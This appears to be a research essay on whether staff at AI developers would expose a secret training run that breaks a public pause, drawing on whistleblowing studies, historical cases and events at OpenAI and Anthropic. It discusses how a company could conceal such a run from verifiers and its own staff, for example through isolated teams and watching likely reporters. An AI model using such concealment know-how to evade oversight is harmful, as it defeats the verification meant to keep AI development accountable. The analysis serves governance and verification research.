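A small exaggeration of the threat can change whether a secret run seems justified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret run does one unit of good if rivals are still training, and three units of harm if they have really stopped, because it restarts a race that had ended. If *G* is the good and *H* the harm, the run is worthwhile only if the probability that rivals are training is greater than *H*/(*G* + *H*), which is 75% in this example. An insider who puts the probability at 60% should oppose the run, but if anxious colleagues talk that person up to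 80%, the same reasoning supports it.

Staff often estimate *q* from little evidence. OpenAI trained for three weeks in October 2026 before announcing that it had resumed. Anyone who had expected OpenAI to restart early would have been right, and would probably have trusted the next announcement less. Pauses that outsiders cannot check therefore strengthen the racing belief, even when companies keep to them.

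### Whether stopping would hand over the lead

In its February policy, Anthropic described the danger of a careful developer stopping while others go ahead without strong protections. It thought this likely enough to prepare for, but wrote that it "has not yet arisen". An insider who defended a covert run would need to show that the danger had since arisen.

The pauses of 2026 make that hard to show. A rival that trained throughout OpenAI's September pause would have gained less than two weeks. Suppose losing so little time does a tenth of the damage in the example above, while exposure of the broken promise does as much harm as before. The insider would then need to be about 97% sure that rivals were still training to think a secret run justified.

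The argument is more persuasive for an open-ended pause. A company that stopped for six months could fall a generation of models behind, lose customers and have less money for safety research. Staff might accept the pause at first and change their minds in the fourth month, when a rival released a better model. A covert run might then begin as a small experiment that nobody on the team regarded as a breach.

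### Why the run would have to be secret

Even if every claim about rivals were true, those claims would only show that the company should resume training. The company could do so openly, since a voluntary pause is a promise it can withdraw. Anthropic has already shown how a developer can withdraw such a promise.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic said it was responding to a collective action problem. It argued that the overall risk from AI depends on several developers, so if one paused while others moved ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become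 less safe. In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons:

- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. On biological weapons, for example, the models passed most of the quick tests, but this was not enough to prove that the risk was high.
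- The political climate had turned against regulation, and governments had been slow to act on AI safety.
- Some of the protections that the old policy would have required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Both promises depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals, and it warns that it will often lack the information to be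 sure.

The policy also sets out a formal process for using the racing argument. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model partly because other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, it must explain publicly how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. Anthropic must publish changes to the policy by the day they take effect, and it had listed four more revisions by 8 July 2026.

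The February change supports the view that staff could come to accept a broken pause, because a company known for caution had put the racing argument into its own rules. Staff who agreed with that argument then might find it easier to apply to a later pause. But Anthropic announced the change before it reached the levels at which the old pledge would have been hardest to keep. It defended the change publicly and took the criticism. Staff persuaded by its case would have good grounds to ask why the company could not be as open about breaking a later pause.

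Secrecy would help a company only if someone would react badly to learning about the training run. After the attack on Hugging Face, a company might fear that Congress would intervene or customers would leave if it resumed training too soon. Staff might accept these reasons, but such reasons concern the company's convenience and don't strengthen the argument about rivals.

The case is different if rivals have also promised to pause. Restarting openly would release them from their promises, but a secret run would let the company get ahead while they remained paused. If they have in fact stopped, the company is cheating rivals that kept their word, not protecting itself in a race. To avoid that conclusion, an insider has to believe both that the rivals are cheating too and that exposing them would not work, which is a much stronger claim than that competitors are ambitious.

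The racing belief can also keep people who think the run is wrong from reporting it. An engineer may believe that the company should have kept its pause but fear that exposing the run would ruin the most careful developer and leave the field to worse ones. That engineer might argue with managers, refuse to work on the run or resign, without telling anyone outside the company.

### What research on loyalty has found

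Psychologists use the term "unethical pro-organisational behaviour" for unethical acts that employees commit to help their employer. The best-known research on it, *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell, 2010), used two field studies to test whether people who identify strongly with their organisation commit more such acts, and whether this depends on a belief that people should repay good treatment. Employees who felt a strong commitment to the company and also believed in repaying good treatment were significantly more likely to act unethically on its behalf, according to KSL's *Professor*.

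AI developers pay very well and tell their staff that the work matters to the whole world, so both conditions are probably common there. A grateful employee might think they owe the company their silence. Equity can also create loyalty, because a large grant can work as a gift that calls for something in return, even after the employee has sold the shares and no longer has anything to lose.

In a later theoretical paper, Umphress and Bingham (2011) suggest that employees justify unethical acts for their company through "neutralization", overlooking the moral content of what they are doing. In a covert run, staff might call the training "evaluation" or "catching up", and talk about schedules and computing budgets rather than a promise to the public. Bingham told KSL that very conscientious employees are much more likely to do unethical things and justify them, because they believe in the company.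 BYU News quotes him describing Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, as a "high-mission, strong-values organization".

These findings concern acts that benefit the company, and silence about someone else's act may be easier still. Research on whistleblowing deals with silence directly. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, describe the decision as a conflict between two moral values. Fairness demands the same treatment for everyone, while loyalty demands special treatment for one's own group. They ran five studies with online workers:

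| Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | Showed whether they valued fairness or loyalty more, then rated how likely they were to report seven offences | A preference for fairness went with more willingness to report (correlation 0.28) |
| 142 | Wrote short essays on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse, then rated the same offences | Average willingness of 4.98 out of 7 after fairness essays and 4.47 after loyalty essays |
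| 151 | Did the same, with the essays presented as a separate study | 4.67 after fairness essays, 4.30 after loyalty essays |
| 135 | Recalled a wrong by someone they knew, which they had either reported or kept quiet about | Those who reported rated fairness 7.98 out of 10 as a reason and loyalty 4.72; those who kept quiet rated fairness 4.51 and loyalty 7.55 |
| 157 | Wrote about fairness or loyalty among online workers, then judged a supposed colleague's poor work | Willingness to report of 4.36 out of 7 after fairness essays, 3.72 after loyalty essays |

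The second and third studies matter most here because Waytz and colleagues randomly assigned which value each person wrote about. A few minutes of writing changed people's answers by about half a point or less. A company that talks about loyalty to the mission every week has far more time to influence its staff, though nobody knows whether the effect accumulates.

The essays had the largest effect when the offender was close to the participant. In the study with 142 people, average willingness to report a family member was 4.44 after fairness essays and 3.56 after loyalty essays. For a stranger, the scores were nearly equal, at 5.48 and 5.37. A company that staffed a covert run with people who had worked together for years would be choosing the relationships in which loyalty matters most.

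Still, the offences in these studies ranged from stealing a dollar from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing, and most answers were hypothetical. In the one study that measured actual behaviour, participants could recommend barring a careless online worker from future studies. None of them risked a career or had to consider whether the offence might benefit humanity.

Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, tested the same idea in real workplaces. They used a 2010 survey of 42,020 US federal employees, of whom 3,770 said they had seen illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year. Dungan and colleagues compared 1,764 who reported it with 1,312 who told nobody, leaving out people who had told only friends, family or co-workers.

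Two moral concerns predicted who reported. The survey measured loyalty through worries such as harming the agency's reputation, damaging relationships with co-workers or seeming disloyal. The odds of reporting were about 12% lower for each extra point on this four-point scale. The survey also measured concern for others, through statements such as "Making a difference in society means more to me than personal achievements", and each extra point on that scale was associated with about 32% higher odds of reporting.

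Because 57% of the people in the comparison had reported, these odds translate into fairly small differences. For a typical person, one more point of loyalty would lower the chance of reporting from 57% to about 54%, while one more point of concern for others would instead raise it to about 64%. The link with loyalty also became too weak to be sure of when Dungan and colleagues accounted for how often the wrongdoing happened and how much it cost. These figures give no reason to think that loyalty alone would silence nearly everyone.

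Fear of retaliation predicted whether people said they would report, but not whether they had. In a second study, 150 workers rated how important 14 factors would be in someone's decision to report. They put retaliation and protection from it near the top, concern for others ninth and loyalty eleventh. Yet only the two moral concerns, concern for others and loyalty, predicted their own willingness to report. Discussions of AI staff that concentrate on equity may likewise overestimate self-interest, though the federal employees did not stand to lose a stake worth millions.

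Dungan and colleagues acknowledge that people answered the survey after deciding whether to report, so those who kept quiet may have emphasised loyalty to excuse themselves. Most of the wrongdoing was waste rather than deception of the public. Only 359 of the people who reported it went outside their agency, and the rest used internal channels, such as a supervisor or the agency's own inspector general. A report to a supervisor would achieve little if the company's leaders had ordered the covert run.

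A further problem in applying this research to AI developers is that their staff may identify with the company's mission. In the federal survey, loyalty discouraged reporting, while concern for others did the most to encourage it. An insider who believes that the company's success protects humanity, however, would see silence as both loyal to colleagues and good for everyone else, so concern for others could discourage reporting. None of these studies measured that situation, but it is the main reason to suspect that AI staff would be less likely to report than other employees.

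### Biopreparat and the Manhattan Project

The closest historical parallel to a covert run is the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked there, and many knew only their own part of the work.

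Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States had a hidden programme of its own and the Soviet Union had to keep up. In fact, the United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969. Alibek stopped believing in the American programme in December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found none. He soon left Biopreparat, and in 1992 he moved to the United States and told officials there what he knew.

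An earlier insider had exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France in October 1989, when the treaty had been in force for 14 years. He described a programme much larger than Western governments had suspected.

Biopreparat shows that able scientists can help break an international promise for years while believing the other side is breaking it too, but not how much that belief contributed to their silence. Soviet scientists could expect prison or worse if they talked, and they could not easily travel abroad or compare notes with Americans. As a defector, Alibek also had a reason to describe his earlier work as an honest mistake.

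AI staff in the United States can check their fears about American rivals far more easily than their fears about Chinese developers, because they change employers, share houses and meet at conferences. Coxon, for example, had seen both OpenAI and Anthropic from the inside. An executive who wanted to justify a covert run would therefore do better to talk about China. An inspection changed Alibek's mind, which suggests that letting staff see evidence of a rival's pause could weaken the justification.

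The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a test of what happens when a rival drops out of a race. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In a 1989 conversation published as the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat said that this fear was his only reason for working on the bomb. The comparison is imperfect, because the case involved no broken promise and Rotblat resigned rather than reporting anything.

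Late in 1944, American intelligence officers reached Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large bomb project. Rotblat said this news made him decide to leave, according to an obituary in The New York Review of Books. He left Los Alamos, the American bomb project's laboratory in New Mexico, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The obituary's author knew of no other scientist who left for that reason.

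Rotblat writes in *Rotblat Account* that the most common reason his colleagues stayed was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. In his view, these groups were a minority with a social conscience, and most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

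His account deserves some caution because he wrote it about forty years later and it casts him in a better light than almost everyone else. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that documents in his private records are inconsistent with parts of his story. He also had a wife in occupied Poland. He and the security officers agreed that he would give worry about her as his reason for leaving, and this may have been partly true.

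If Rotblat was broadly right about his colleagues, the belief that they were in a race mattered less than they had thought. It brought people into the project, but when it no longer applied, they had other reasons to stay. Insiders at an AI company might likewise not report a covert run even if they had proof that rivals had stopped, because they might want to see whether the new model worked or hope that it would cure diseases.

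The New York Review of Books reports that the security officers also threatened Rotblat with arrest if he told colleagues why he was leaving. Some of those colleagues might have stayed anyway, but they never had to answer his argument in person. A company that split the staff on a covert run into small, isolated groups would also make it hard for doubts to spread, even without threats.

### Staff who see the pause as the mission

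Identifying with the company's mission can also lead an insider to report. Many people joined AI developers because they feared the technology could cause a catastrophe, and they chose employers that promised to take the danger seriously. To them, a pause may be the clearest sign that the company meant that promise. They would see a secret run as a betrayal of the mission, and the leaders who ordered it as the disloyal ones.

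Research gives this reply some support. Waytz and colleagues point out that loyalty can extend from friends and family to society, and suggest that encouraging a "larger loyalty" could make people more willing to report. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) go further and treat whistleblowing partly as a choice between loyalties. They argue that the decision depends on how abstractly a person thinks about the situation, and that reminding employees of the wider groups they belong to may remove some of the barriers to reporting.

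How a company explains its pause could therefore affect what staff do later. Telling them that training must stop because the models are dangerous gives every insider a reason to object if it secretly continues, but staff may see little wrong in ending the pause early if leaders describe it internally as a concession to nervous politicians. Amodei's promise to investors that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure is the first kind of message, and an insider could cite it when objecting to him.

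Anthropic also tries to make reporting part of an employee's job. Under its policy, staff can report possible breaches, anonymously if they wish, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. At least one of the executives who can receive reports must not answer to the officer in charge of the policy. These rules could help staff see reporting as loyal. However, the channel covers breaches of the policy itself, which might not include breaking a pause that the company announced separately, such as the one in August.

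This reply has a problem, because a company picking a covert team would probably choose people who believed in the race and avoid anyone who had argued for a longer pause. Resignations would make the choice easier, since the people who leave over safety are often those who would have objected. When Rotblat sailed home, the project lost someone prepared to act on his doubts, while colleagues who shared them but feared for their careers stayed. Staff who see the pause as the mission are therefore more likely to be outside the covert team, where they could discover the run only by accident.

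## The view that someone would report it

A single insider can expose a hidden training run. People who expect someone to report it can therefore grant that most staff would keep quiet, either to protect their shares or because they think the run is justified, and still expect a secret shared by a hundred people to come out.

### The arithmetic of many insiders

If 100 insiders know about a covert run, each has a 2% chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance of at least one report is then about 87%. In general, if *n* insiders each independently report with probability *p*, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The numbers in this part are illustrative, since nobody has measured how likely AI staff are to report a broken pause.

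However, colleagues do not decide independently, because they listen to the same leaders, own shares in the same company and hear the same fears about rivals. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said people there think nobody else will behave responsibly, so they must do it themselves despite the risk. If that belief persuades one member of a covert team to stay quiet, it will probably persuade many of the others.

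For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the team is so loyal that nobody would report, and that otherwise each insider has a 4% chance of reporting. Each insider's average chance is still 2%, and the expected number of reports is still two. But the chance of at least one report falls to about 49%, because it is zero if the team is that loyal and about 98% if it isn't.

| Insiders who know | Chance of a report if they decide independently | Chance of a report with shared loyalty |
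|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 30 | 45% | 35% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 50% |

When staff share a loyalty, adding more people soon stops making a report more likely. Loyalty therefore lowers the chance of a report much more in a team of 300 than in a team of ten, where a report is unlikely anyway. This is a serious problem for the view that someone would talk, because that view relies on teams being large.

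Insiders who would each prefer that a colleague take the risk face what game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose each insider would gain twice as much from exposure as they would lose by reporting. An insider who reports keeps half the benefit after subtracting that loss. An insider who waits gets the whole benefit, but only if somebody else reports. If everyone reasons alike, they settle where the chance that somebody else reports is one half, because reporting and waiting are then equally good.

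With two insiders, each then has a 50% chance of reporting, and the run is exposed 75% of the time. With 100 insiders, each has only about a 0.7% chance of reporting, and the run is exposed about half the time. More witnesses make exposure less likely in this model because each can rely on more people to report.

Real insiders do not calculate this precisely, and some would not want the run exposed at all. They may also be unsure how many others know about it. Splitting a covert team into isolated groups would give each doubter less reason to assume that someone else will report it.

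### Insiders who hold no shares in the lab

If shared loyalty is the problem, adding people from outside the lab could raise the chance of a report more than adding the same number of people who share the team's loyalties. If 20 data-centre workers and suppliers' staff also knew of the run in the example above, and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would rise from 49% to 66%. Another 20 people with the same loyalties as the original team would raise it by only about half a percentage point.

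A technician at a cloud company or an engineer at a chip supplier normally has no equity in the lab, so they lose little if the lab's value falls. They may own shares in their own employer, but that employer usually has other customers. They also have less reason to treat the lab's mission as their own. But their employer will not want to lose the lab as a customer, and contractors are often easier to dismiss than permanent staff.

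A supplier's electricians might find it easier to report in secret than the company's own researchers, because a company hiding a run would watch its researchers first. Baker and colleagues propose visits to a verifier's building for staff whom a violator may be filming or whose computers it may have compromised. For employees whom the violator is not watching closely, they think existing tools for anonymous communication online, such as Tor, may be enough.

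However, these people would usually know less. Baker and colleagues write that measurements such as power use may show whether a cluster is developing AI models or running finished ones, but are too coarse to check narrower rules. A technician who recognised training during OpenAI's narrow August 2026 pause could not have told from that alone whether OpenAI was breaching it. If a developer had promised to stop all training at that site, the same observation would be strong evidence of a breach.

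Suppliers of training material face a similar problem. AI developers buy some of their training tasks from outside firms, and a firm that received a large order during a pause might wonder why. But the developer could be preparing for when training resumes.

A partial observation can be useful if somebody can follow it up. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations, which would look suspicious because it doesn't fit the company's aims. A technician who knew nothing about AI training could tell a verifier which cluster had been busy, and the verifier could compare that with what the company had declared. Without a verifier, the technician would have to get a journalist interested in a pattern of power use.

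### What known whistleblowers have in common

The 2% in the example is invented, and there are no figures from AI companies to replace it. The closest evidence comes from people who reported other kinds of wrongdoing. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied such people to find out what might encourage AI staff to come forward. (Baker also led the work on verification.)

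Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by Wikipedia and the other by the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, they used interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the report. Each case typically took one and a half to three hours to research.

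Many results are ranges because the sources left some cases unclear. The lower figure includes only the clear cases, and the upper figure also includes all the unclear ones.

| Feature of the case | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Motive at least partly moral | At least 87% |
| Motive partly a grudge | At least 33% |
| Motive partly financial | 27% |
| Deterred by social costs, such as loss of standing | 47–77% |
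| Deterred by fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Deterred by doubt that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |
| Deterred by concern about the effect on the organisation | 7–17% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |

Much of the data on whistleblowers supports the view that someone would talk. The average whistleblower was 45 years old, and at least half had a postgraduate degree. At least 90% worked for the organisation that did wrong, and about 80% of those were mid-level employees or executives. Between 20% and 33% had taken part in the wrongdoing. Seniority and involvement therefore do not reliably keep people quiet, and members of a covert team would have a lot in common with these whistleblowers.

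Intelligence was the most common industry, with 20% of the cases, and three of the 30 came from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Intelligence agencies vet their staff for loyalty, divide secrets among small groups and can have leakers imprisoned, which goes well beyond what an AI company can do. Still, the NSA employs tens of thousands of people, so three famous cases over several decades are weak evidence of how often its staff report what they see.

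The finding on motives also suggests that money doesn't decide everything. Money played a part in 27% of cases, but few of the whistleblowers could expect an award, which is one reason Beri and Baker recommend offering awards. In an earlier study they cite, pharmaceutical whistleblowers could claim 15–25% of the money recovered through their lawsuits, yet their top three motives were still integrity, justice and altruism. People have a reason to describe their own motives as noble, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case in their own study before deciding what the motives were.

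The study's main weakness, which Beri and Baker acknowledge, is that the sample contains only people who reported and whose reports had an effect. They looked for information on colleagues who knew and stayed silent, and used what they found when judging motives, but it was too limited to publish as separate figures.

This matters most for the low figure of 7% on concern for the organisation. If 1,000 employees discovered wrongdoing, 900 might keep quiet to avoid harming their employer, and ten of the other 100 might report it. A researcher who studied only those ten would find that concern for the organisation had deterred none of them, although it had silenced 90% of the employees who knew. The 7% figure is therefore consistent with loyalty silencing anywhere from very few employees to almost all of them.

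Likewise, the finding that 87% had moral motives suggests that people who report tend to act on conscience, but it doesn't show how likely someone with a conscience is to report. To learn what separates people who report from those who don't, researchers need data on both, so the survey of US federal employees that Dungan and colleagues analysed is a better guide to the effect of loyalty. They found that the effect was real but fairly small.

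The sample also favours famous cases. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, and two of those four later lost it. Beri and Baker think anonymous reporting is probably more common among whistleblowers in general, because a story with a named person is more likely to become well known. With 30 cases, each one shifts a result by more than three percentage points.

A report might also come too late to stop a covert training run. At least 67% of the whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That was often soon enough to matter, because the typical case of continuing wrongdoing lasted about three years. OpenAI's September 2026 pause lasted 11 days. An insider who took two months to decide would have reported a breach of that pause long after it ended. Such a report could still lead to penalties, and the prospect of one might deter executives from starting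 a covert run.

Half of the whistleblowers' first reports went to someone inside the organisation. At least 83% of their last reports went outside it, as those who got nowhere turned to more independent bodies. Reporting internally first could be dangerous for an insider at an AI company, because a manager who knew about the covert run would learn who had doubts and could take away that person's access before they took the report any further.

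### Two researchers who were willing to lose equity

AI companies have had a few cases of their own, and two show how much some staff are prepared to give up. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and left in April 2024. He refused to sign the company's exit agreement, even though he expected to lose his vested equity as a result. TIME puts that equity at about $2 million.

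In a discussion that simeon_c started on the online forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo wrote that the equity would probably have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. When another user asked him to clarify, he confirmed that the equity was the 85% and everything else they owned was the 15%. Combined with TIME's estimate, that would leave the family with roughly $350,000 without the equity.

Kokotajlo probably kept the shares, because OpenAI soon withdrew its threat to cancel vested equity. In Patel's 2025 podcast interview *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who later worked with Kokotajlo, described him as having "attempted to sacrifice millions of dollars". Alexander did not say outright what happened to the shares, but we can judge Kokotajlo's willingness by what he expected when he refused.

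Kokotajlo explained in the same forum discussion that he had refused because he wanted to keep his ability to criticise OpenAI, but that he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined. A report of a covert run would consist mainly of confidential facts, so the refusal did not free him to make one. Another user observed that people who have signed broad confidentiality agreements tend to share almost nothing about their employer, because they are unsure what they can legally say.

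Kokotajlo first raised his concerns inside the company. Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* reports that he told the New York Times he had urged Sam Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman said he agreed but little changed. In June 2024, Kokotajlo signed the open letter on the right to warn the public, along with ten other current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind. The letter asked for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators. It also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who go public after official channels have failed.

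The second case is Coxon, who had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. A week before he resigned, he switched to safety research, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, but this did not relieve what he called a "feeling of impending doom". On 8 September, he announced on X that he was leaving and wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly."

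Coxon left Anthropic after four months. Its staff must stay for six before any equity vests, but he said that the money had barely affected his decision. Mills reports that Coxon still held equity in OpenAI. That gave him more security than Kokotajlo had, but it also meant that he was publicly attacking a company whose shares he owned.

Both men accepted a large and nearly certain loss. In the earlier example, resigning would cost the insider all $3 million of unvested shares, while reporting a covert run would cost $2.2 million on average. So the money alone should not stop someone willing to resign on principle from reporting. Other things still could, such as the threat of a lawsuit over confidential information or the harm to colleagues.

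Neither case shows that a researcher would report a broken pause. Kokotajlo left because he had lost confidence in how OpenAI would behave in future, and Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. As far as the public record indicates, neither had a secret breach to disclose. Coxon resigned and criticised Anthropic, though Axios called him a whistleblower.

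### The departure of dissenters

One objection to this view is that the people most willing to make sacrifices tend to leave, as Kokotajlo and Coxon did. If such people leave before a covert run starts, they will never learn of it, and the remaining staff will be more loyal on average.

OpenAI's safety staff shrank in this way in 2024. In an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on the long-term risks of very advanced AI were left. Those who had gone included co-founder John Schulman and both leaders of the team responsible for controlling AI systems more capable than humans. He said the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". This is one critic's estimate, and he could not speak for everyone's reasons for leaving.

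The effect of such departures depends on how willingness to report is spread among the staff. In the first example, all 100 insiders had a 2% chance of reporting. If five of them left, the chance of at least one report would fall only from 87% to 85%. If instead five people each had a 40% chance and the other 95 would never report, the average would still be 2%. The chance of at least one report would then be 92%, but it would drop to zero if those five left.

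The second pattern seems closer to the truth. Very few people have given up millions of dollars over their concerns about AI, while thousands have stayed and kept their equity. A company would not need to identify the likely reporters if most of them had already resigned. Dismissals can also remove likely reporters, and the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 may have been among those most likely to speak up.

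Departures can also change how the remaining staff think. Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives. He was not surprised that AI companies conclude that winning the race would be good for humanity. If those who disagree leave, the remaining staff hear fewer arguments against that conclusion, and their decisions become more alike. The company then moves towards the right-hand column of the first table, where adding insiders hardly helps.

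But not everyone with serious doubts leaves. Kokotajlo said that he had friends still working on safety at OpenAI, some on other teams. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with his concerns and put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70%, according to The Free Press Journal. People who monitor agents, as Williams does, are among those who might notice a run that should not be happening. But fear of AI can also strengthen the racing belief, so it does not by itself make someone likely to report.

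Anthropic may also have lost fewer dissenters than OpenAI. RMF24, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Coxon was one of the first employees to leave Anthropic over the risks of AI, while several people had already left OpenAI and other companies for that reason. This could mean more people who might report a broken pause remain at Anthropic, or that its staff trust the company more and would find it harder to believe it had broken a pause.

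A company can choose a covert team only by how loyal people seem at the start. Coxon trained models for three years before he decided that neither of his employers was acting responsibly, including the second, which he had chosen because he trusted it more. A member of a covert team who changed their mind in the same way could resign as he did, and would leave with first-hand knowledge that the company had broken its pause.

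## What the November 2023 OpenAI staff letter shows

After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, 747 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The board, whose job was to oversee Altman, agreed to reinstate him within five days. Kokotajlo and Coxon had each acted alone and against their employer, whereas these employees acted together to support their chief executive. People who expect staff to stay silent about a broken pause can cite the letter as a sign of how far staff will go for their leaders, though how much it shows depends on why they signed.

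### From the dismissal to Altman's return

In 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its directors' duty was to pursue its mission of benefiting humanity rather than to serve investors. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They also removed Greg Brockman from the board, and he then resigned from the company.

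On Saturday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, joined others in pressing for Altman's return, according to Fortune (2023). SemiAnalysis reports that most employees publicly declared support for him that night, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whom the board had just made interim chief executive. On Sunday, Murati told a director that she planned to bring Altman back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Just before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman. Microsoft also committed to hiring any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them.

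On Monday 20 November, staff sent the board a letter calling on every director to resign. They wrote that they were "unable to work for or with people that lack competence, judgment and care" for the mission and the employees. They warned that they might move to Microsoft if the directors stayed, and said Microsoft had assured them that there were jobs for everyone. Fortune reported over 500 signatures that morning, from a staff of about 700. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported more than 700 of 770 by the evening, and *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reported 747 of 770, or 97%, by the end of the day. Sutskever also signed, after apologising on social media for his part in the dismissal.

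The other three directors held out at first and were prepared to test whether people would leave. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, the board announced an agreement on Tuesday night under which Altman would return. On Wednesday 22 November, Nadella publicly welcomed the changes to the board. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined the board, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left, and D'Angelo stayed. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, writes that the threat of losing so many staff ended the dispute, and that Microsoft's job guarantee forced the board to act.

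### The pending share sale

When the board removed Altman, OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares in a tender offer led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. The offer valued the company at $86 billion. Mathews (2023), in *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table*, reports that an offer in April had valued it at $29 billion, so the valuation had almost tripled in seven months. Thrive had not yet sent the money. According to the South China Morning Post, it was still willing to go ahead on the assumption that Altman would return. Some other investors were considering writing down their stakes to zero.

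The sums were large for ordinary staff as well as executives. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarises interviews that Business Insider held soon afterwards with current and former employees, and gives a typical equity package as $2 million over four years. A package worth $2 million at the April valuation would have been worth about $5.9 million at a valuation of $86 billion, if its value rose in line with the company's.

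DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* reports that one employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake. A former employee called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Money would explain the bluff. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match salaries, and one employee doubted that it would pay for the equity people left behind. Leaving would probably have destroyed the holdings that many of the staff were trying to save.

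These interviews are good evidence that some people signed for money, but they come from a handful of anonymous staff and cannot show how many did. Money does not easily explain why Sutskever signed. He estimated in 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). The stake would have been worth far less in 2023 but still a fortune, and he risked it by voting to dismiss Altman just before a share sale. He has since said under oath that he was not worried about losing his equity that weekend. He has reason to deny a financial motive, but his vote makes the denial easier to believe.

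### Belief in the mission, and in Altman

The best evidence on other motives comes from a trial. Elon Musk, another co-founder, sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, and several people involved in the events of November 2023 testified in an Oakland court in spring 2026. The jury found for OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict therefore does not settle whether the board was right about Altman, but the witnesses testified under oath and under their own names.

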